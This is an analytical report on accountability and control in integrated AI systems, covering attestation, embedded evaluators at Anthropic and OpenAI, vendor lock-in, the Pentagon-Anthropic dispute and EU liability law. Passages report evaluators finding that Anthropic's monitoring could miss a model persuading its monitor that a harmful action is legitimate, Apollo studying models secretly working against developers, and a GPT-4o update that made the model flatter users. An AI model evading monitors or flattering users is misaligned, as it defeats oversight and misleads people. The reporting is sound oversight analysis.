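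Attestation would catch a swapped or compressed model if the vendor had published the fingerprint of the right one, but it wouldn't catch bad software that the vendor had approved. In September 2025, servers with the faulty TPU compiler would have passed because they were running the software Anthropic intended. The routing fault might have shown up, but only if the approved list had separated the servers for long prompts from the others.

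The customer also has to trust whoever controls the signing keys. If Anthropic ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs with attestation, the customer would rely on Nvidia and the CPU maker, usually Intel or AMD. A false attestation would require one of those companies to cheat for Anthropic's benefit, or someone to steal a key. On a TPU, Google would vouch for Anthropic's software. Google is an investor in Anthropic, but it is a separate company with a reputation to lose.

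The check is much weaker if the chip's designer also operates the servers and sells the model, as Google does when it runs Gemini on TPUs and OpenAI will when it runs GPT on Jalapeño. Such a company could sign a false statement without anyone else's help. It could also easily attach a device to its own servers, which an ordinary hacker would struggle to do. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and to forge statements, including ones that defeated Nvidia's GPU protection.

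Integration makes attestation easier to build, because one company can change every layer, but it also removes the independence that makes attestation useful. Vendors could reduce this problem by giving an outside body control over the root key, from which all the certificates derive, and by letting independent laboratories examine samples of the chips. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia already back Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that measures software and signs statements about it. Using Caliptra would let outsiders check the design, but they would still have to confirm that the manufactured chips match it.

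### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but trusted outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares these outsiders to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR has a contract rather than the legal powers of a bank examiner.

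The Japanese newspaper article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. It argues that a leak of the architecture would be damaging and that assessors seldom need it to judge risk, though it may share details when they do. The six must keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

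METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and what access it actually had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels for evaluators, the company chooses what information they receive, and they can't publish without its approval.

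Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR and other nonprofits are discussing trials that they would pay for themselves. But according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The direct payment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard of independence. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and wants a pooled or government fund to take over eventually.

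OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a defined task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors see "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what their task requires.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task and access | Publication |
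|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months. Whether models could secretly work against their developers; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site. Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
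| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can ask for delays and for the redaction of confidential information. In Apollo's case, that can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permissions like this "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They let readers see that something is missing, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence.

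Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the work valuable. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI more than an outside assessment. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But the programme starts with training and internal use, so a paying customer who suspects a compressed model or a routing fault would learn little from it.

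### What METR found, and what it could print

METR's earlier reviews show that an outsider can be useful even with limited access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Only one response was affected, but the survey was small, and readers of the public report could not have found the error.

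On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section, from the August report, covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

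They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. For example, they thought Anthropic's test of how well models can hide their actions was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's monitoring, because the test left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

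The internal version described worrying behaviour, and the monitoring system's response to it, in examples that the public version left out. Those examples led the reviewers to believe that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items and to have people attack the monitoring system end to end. The public report had given readers too favourable an impression, which is strong evidence for giving assessors private access.

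More access then led Anthropic to redact more. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

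METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So Anthropic did not stop METR from disagreeing with it in public. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though, and they now rely partly on METR where they previously relied on Anthropic.

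### An auditor by the end of the year

More outside assessors are expected under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, each must also have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

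Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments that do have dates don't cover what an auditor may see or publish, so a company could meet them with an arrangement much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run models from both OpenAI and Anthropic for many business customers, are not among the six companies.

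Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. This objection is strong for assessing loss-of-control risk but much weaker for checking which model a server is running, because an auditor with access to routing records and software fingerprints could compare the deployed model with the tested one using existing methods. So far neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that any of its assessors will do this.

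## Who can change a deployed system, and who can leave it?

Even a customer who could detect every change to a model might be unable to refuse one. Whether they can refuse depends largely on who runs the model. A person using ChatGPT gets whatever OpenAI serves that day, while a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep that model as long as it likes. Customers gain more control over their current system as they do more of the work of running it, but nearly all of them still depend on another company for the next version.

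### Four ways to get a model

| Who can change or stop it | Consumer product | Vendor's API | Model in the customer's cloud | Open weights on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, by supplying a new version | Customer |
| Instructions | Vendor; users can add preferences | Customer writes most; vendor can add its own | Mostly customer | Customer |
| Safeguards | Vendor | Mostly vendor | Vendor, cloud company and customer, depending on the contract | Customer |
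| Version | Vendor | Customer, among those still on sale | Customer, until the vendor or cloud company ends support | Customer |
| Price | Vendor | Vendor, within any contract | Vendor and cloud company, within any contract | Customer pays for hardware and power; the weights are often free |
| Stopping the service | Vendor | Vendor | Cloud company; vendor only through its contracts | Only the customer |

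Customers can stop using any of these systems, so the last row shows who else can stop them.

The third arrangement varies most. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two parts of the US government that had very different versions of Claude. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that ran on other companies' platforms. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The CDC needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

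Open weights give customers the most power, but only over the layers they run. Lambert's test in Interconnects for a truly open system is whether the user can modify and control every level. A system that runs downloaded weights on rented GPUs fails this test because the GPUs' owner can stop the service.

### GPT-4o, changed and then withdrawn

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened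 the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

ChatGPT users could not decline the update, and OpenAI had not announced it because it expected the change to be subtle. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery the update had caused. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI controlled the model for all users, it spread the fault quickly but could also remove it quickly, without users having to do anything.

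The episode also shows a weakness in relying on customers to discipline a vendor by leaving. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. A competitor with a less flattering model might have lost customers to OpenAI, at least for a while.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others were attached to its personality and described losing a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 the company announced it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and many of them protested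 again.

OpenAI had a reasonable commercial case for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because a model with few users runs in smaller batches, which makes each answer cost more. It kept dated versions of GPT-4o in its API at the time, so a determined subscriber could have reached the model through other software, but without ChatGPT's memory and interface.

### What a fixed version protects

API customers can avoid silent updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated copy of a model instead of using a name that always points to the newest one. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of GPT-4o would not have received the update that made the model flatter users.

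Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the rest of the system. Anthropic's server faults in August 2025, for example, could degrade a pinned model's answers. A vendor can also change its filters, usage limits and prices, or cut off a customer it sees as a rival, without changing the version number. People who use the vendor's own harness also get its updates.

A pinned version also lasts only until the vendor retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Amazon, which also sells Claude through its Bedrock service, promised at least six months' notice, so customers of the same model could get very different notice depending on where they bought it. OpenAI promised in its consumer terms to give 30 days' notice before raising a subscription price, but it gave ChatGPT users no notice when it first withdrew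 GPT-4o and 15 days' notice when it withdrew the model for good.

Whether 60 days is enough depends on how much a company has built. If it has 40 automated tasks and an engineer needs three days to move and retest each one, the move takes 120 working days of labor. Sixty calendar days contain about 42 working days, so two engineers would run out of time and three would barely finish. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as Anthropic exists, but this doesn't give customers a right to run them.

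### What it costs to leave

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) argues that vendors can lock in developers by bundling tools with a model, and that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant" to another.

**Prompts** often contain months of small corrections for one model's habits, and some of these can make another model worse.

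A company that changes vendors needs **tool** connections that the new vendor's software can use. This has become easier since Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for describing tools to a model, in 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, so a company can connect its customer database once and use that connection with several vendors' agents.

Tests are easy to forget when budgeting for a move to a new model. A company that has no record of what good answers look like can't tell whether the new model is good enough, and detecting a small drop in quality can take thousands of answers. But tests are the easiest part of a move to reuse, so writing them for one move makes the next one cheaper.

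**Stored data** includes conversations, files, the product's memory of each user and any customised models. A customer that pays OpenAI to train a custom version of GPT on its own data can use that version but can't download the weights.

**Staff habits** are the hardest to transfer. People learn what an assistant gets wrong and how to ask for what they want, and they have to relearn some of this when they switch models.

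A company can reduce these costs by choosing an open harness, such as OpenCode, and keeping it when it changes models. With a routing service such as OpenRouter, switching models may require changing only a line of code. But the company may still have to rewrite prompts and retrain staff, and it also depends on the routing service, which can raise its price or shut down.

Data-portability rules help customers move their stored data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the notice a cloud provider can require from a departing customer to two months. It generally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move, and it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. A company can use these rules to take its records to a new vendor, but the new model may still behave differently from the old one, and a GPT-4o user who exported every conversation would still have lost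 access to the model.

Even moderate switching costs give a vendor some power over price. If the 120 days of work in the earlier example cost $1,000 a day, moving would cost $120,000. A company that spends $50,000 a month on AI would save $10,000 a month by moving to a rival that charges 20 percent less, so the move would take a year to pay for itself, and by then both models would probably be out of date.

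### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has more bargaining power than almost any other customer, yet in 2026 it argued that Anthropic's influence over Claude made the model a security risk.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could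 do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department issued formal designations under two laws in March. It allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests that even the Pentagon could not stop using it quickly.

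The department's main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

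Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude on the department's systems. A deployed copy stays the same until a new model replaces it, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model first. Anthropic also couldn't see the department's prompts, so it had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions. The government then dropped its argument about interference during an operation and said instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

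On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had also denied it due process. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

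The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard Anthropic's challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing "an active military conflict" (as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law at issue covers anyone who manipulates a product in a way that could deny its function, whatever the motive. The lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

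In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" means deliberate deception because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

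The two courts reached different results, but the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Their main factual disagreement is about why the government acted.

Katsas was right about the technology in one respect. A customer can freeze a closed model but can't improve it, so the vendor has influence over any customer that needs to keep up. Testing reduces this risk without removing it. But the same is true of every closed model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that would also fit the closed models of Anthropic's competitors. Unlike them, Anthropic had stated its limits openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

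The government has a better argument about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the department, says that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials answerable to voters should set the terms of war. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another vendor, which both sides agree it may do, but a weaker reason for a designation that also keeps contractors from using Claude in the department's work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

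On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the D.C. designation remains in force, but the one Lin struck down does not.

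### Countries as customers

A government that buys AI from abroad depends on the vendor's government as well as the vendor. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose the packages, which combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Federal loans and guarantees can support the deals. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

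A package could suit a country that has few engineers to assemble the parts itself. It would also give one group of suppliers the powers that the table above divides among several parties. The order requires each proposal to explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and the buyer's control depends heavily on the answer. An American operator can stop the service, while a local operator can keep the existing system running but will still need American chips and new versions of the models. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that Washington may try to direct what an AI vendor supplies and on what terms. A careful buyer would ask for local operation, a copy of the weights that it can keep using, and the right to run other companies' models on the same machines.

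The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded, but companies can still become dependent on the model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. A company that uses a Chinese model such as Kimi through a routing service could probably replace it much sooner. The warning is more plausible for a company that has trained its own model on top of Chinese weights, because it would have to repeat that training on a different model and then retest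 everything built on the result.

These companies also depend on future releases. Moonshot can't delete Kimi from an American server, but it could stop publishing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Kimi's users would then have to keep an ageing model, pay to develop a successor themselves, or switch suppliers.

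## Who answers when an integrated system causes harm?

A vendor's mistake can injure people who never dealt with the vendor, such as a patient whose hospital bought its software. Integration helps these people because fewer companies can blame each other, but it also hurts them because the company they accuse holds nearly all the evidence. New EU rules reduce both effects when somebody is physically injured. A business that loses money gets little help from these rules and has to rely mostly on contracts the vendors write.

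### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers she described. The best known is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for a failure. The other three are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it had made a choice, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do.

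Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One company, AECL, built the machine and wrote its software, so the hospitals knew whom to ask. But AECL at first insisted that the machine could not have caused the injuries. A physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce the fault, which was possible because the machine was in their building. A hospital that uses a hosted AI model may find that the vendor has replaced the faulty version before anyone investigates.

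Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, examine this problem in chains of companies. An application may use one company's model, run on another's cloud and pass its results to a third. Each company knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but often none beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". It makes risks hard to assess because the developer doesn't know how customers will use the model, and customers don't know how the developer trained it.

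They also argue that the ownership problem Nissenbaum described has become more serious. A company that sells access through an API can change or withdraw the product at any time, whereas one that sold software on a disk in 1996 lost most of its control over that copy. Yet the API company still disclaims responsibility in its terms for what happens when people use the product.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One had built translation demonstrations from existing components and knew the output might be biased, but believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared the work to making equipment that produces pipe, which a customer might turn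 into gun barrels.

Widder and Nafus treat the largest integrated companies, which build and deploy their own products, as a separate case. Their interviews therefore show how responsibility gets lost between companies, but not that it is any clearer inside Google or OpenAI.

### Does one company make it simpler?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a risk can go unmanaged in a supply chain. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, or may not realise it has created one. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

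By that standard, an integrated vendor should bear a lot of responsibility. It also has no commercial reason to withhold information from its own teams. But it can own every layer and still miss a risk, especially one caused by an interaction between parts of the system. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic controlled both the model and the harness when an instruction to write less combined badly with other prompt changes and made Claude Code worse at coding.

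Responsibility can also become unclear inside a company. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the obstacles to AI accountability into nine categories, includes the case in which teams and levels of management share responsibility until nobody in particular is answerable. This is a bigger obstacle to preventing the next accident than to compensating the victim. The victim can sue the company without finding the employee at fault, but the company can pay compensation without anyone inside it having to change anything.

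The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models tries to deal with this by requiring companies that sign it to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who hold these responsibilities must also get enough money, staff, computing power and information to carry them out. The code is voluntary, and a manager who holds one of these responsibilities still answers to the company rather than to an injured person.

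### A hospital, a transcription update and a sepsis alarm

Hopkins and colleagues compare integrated and separate suppliers using a hypothetical hospital. An electronic records platform stores patients' notes. A speech-to-text model adds what doctors dictate, and another company's model reads the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The speech-to-text company releases an update that improves the model overall but makes it worse at recognising a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The wrong words end up in patients' records, so the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk. Doctors respond too slowly, and several hospitals let their contracts with the sepsis company lapse. That company may not know that the speech-to-text model exists, let alone that it has changed.

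An example with invented numbers shows how hard this would be to notice. Suppose a hospital treats 400 sepsis cases a year and the alarm normally misses 80 of them, or 20 percent. After the update, it misses 40 percent of the cases handled by the affected doctors, who treat a tenth of the patients. The hospital would have about eight extra misses a year, which is within normal year-to-year variation. A vendor with records from 500 such hospitals would have about 4,000 extra misses and could easily see the change. An integrated vendor is more likely to have those records, but it could also withhold what it found.

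Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates the people who were hurt, and prevention keeps it from happening at all or from happening again. Each response must be technically and legally possible, and the parties whose help it requires must either agree to help or have no choice.

| Response | One integrated vendor | Separate suppliers |
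|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The hospital may have to give up the whole bundle to escape one bad part | The hospital can replace the sepsis model, but a new one may read the same faulty records |
| Repair | The vendor can fix any part, but it decides when and for whom | The sepsis company must discover the cause and persuade another company to fix it |
| Reparation | The vendor holds the records and can blame the way the hospital used the product | Claims are fairly straightforward if the cause is known; otherwise each supplier can blame another |
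| Prevention | The vendor can test each update against all its products | Suppliers need common tests and advance notice of each other's updates |

The paper also considers a market in which one company makes both models but the records platform stays independent. The platform's owner can watch what goes into the records and how the sepsis model responds. The owner may spot a harmful update and press for a repair, but can't change either model.

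Integration seems better for repair and prevention, but worse for recourse, than separate suppliers. Which arrangement is better for reparation depends on whether the victim can find the cause. These are predictions from theories of how organisations behave, not observations of real accidents. Integration may also do less for prevention than this comparison suggests, because the vendor can save money by testing its updates less if the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost of failures. The vendor has a good reason to test if it pays for those failures itself, so the effect of integration depends partly on how the law assigns the cost.

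### The EU's three roles

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and organisations that deploy those systems. Most duties for systems apply only to those the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates.

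| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, show that the system meets the rules before selling it, and monitor it afterwards | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products |
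| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The same dates |

A vendor that provides both the model and the system has both sets of duties, but it no longer has to share some information outside the company. If Anthropic supplies Claude to a maker of medical software, it must tell that company about the model's abilities and limits. If Anthropic made the software itself, no outside company would need this information to build the product. Anthropic would still have to document the model for regulators, but one fewer independent reader would have a reason to find mistakes.

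Integration also changes who supervises the vendor. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities oversee most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The original Act also let the AI Office supervise a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments expanded the Office's enforcement role. A single regulator with enough staff could then trace a fault from the product into the model without needing another authority's help.

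A customer can become a provider without building a model if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes one substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that turned a general assistant into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then no longer count as that system's provider.

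Cobbe and colleagues criticised a similar rule in the Commission's 2021 draft Act. They argued that it could make a customer responsible for how somebody else had trained a model, while the company that trained it would have no obligations. The 2026 amendments partly meet this objection. Article 25, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

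But the original provider does not have that duty if it has clearly told customers not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could put such a sentence in its standard terms. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without the help it needed to meet them. Another paragraph of the same article requires anyone who supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider will get. This might still help the hospital, though the two paragraphs are not easy to reconcile.

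Customers rarely take over the duties attached to the model itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies that adapt GPT or Kimi to their own data would use nearly that much.

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities rather than to victims. An injured person who wants compensation has to use other laws.

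### A product that its maker can still change

The most important of these laws is about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous law. For a service that changes every few weeks, courts may have to decide when an update amounts to a new product.

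The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under the new directive, software is a product. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes a model's weights may still be liable.

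Suppose the sepsis company had built its alarm on Claude, and a defect in Claude made the alarm miss a patient who then died. The sepsis company would be liable as the product's manufacturer and Anthropic as the manufacturer of a defective component. The family could claim the full amount from either company. If the family collected a €400,000 court award from the sepsis company, that company could try to recover a share from Anthropic under national law.

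In the example of Hopkins and colleagues, the speech-to-text model is a component of the records platform, not of the alarm. The patient could try to claim from the platform and the speech-to-text company. The sepsis alarm's maker might be liable too, because a court must consider the foreseeable effects on a product of other products used with it. If it is liable, it can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that another company also contributed to the harm. Separate suppliers can therefore still blame each other, but for physical injuries they will mostly do so after the victim has been paid. This removes much of the advantage that an integrated vendor would otherwise offer a claimant.

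The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates and consent to another company's changes. An integrated vendor that can alter every layer would therefore find it hard to argue that a fault arose after the product had left its control.

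Vendors hold most of the evidence, but under the directive a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once claimants have shown that their case is plausible, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A patient might therefore win without identifying the update that corrupted the records, although the defendant can rebut these presumptions.

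Integration could make it easier for a patient to get evidence. The directive requires disclosure from the defendant, and only of evidence the defendant has. A patient who sued only the sepsis company might get nothing about the speech-to-text update, because another company held the records. If one vendor made both models, a single disclosure order could cover the records for both.

But the directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. The hospital couldn't recover its extra costs, and the sepsis company couldn't recover its lost contracts. Someone who loses money because an AI agent makes a bad purchase can't use the directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer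 to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

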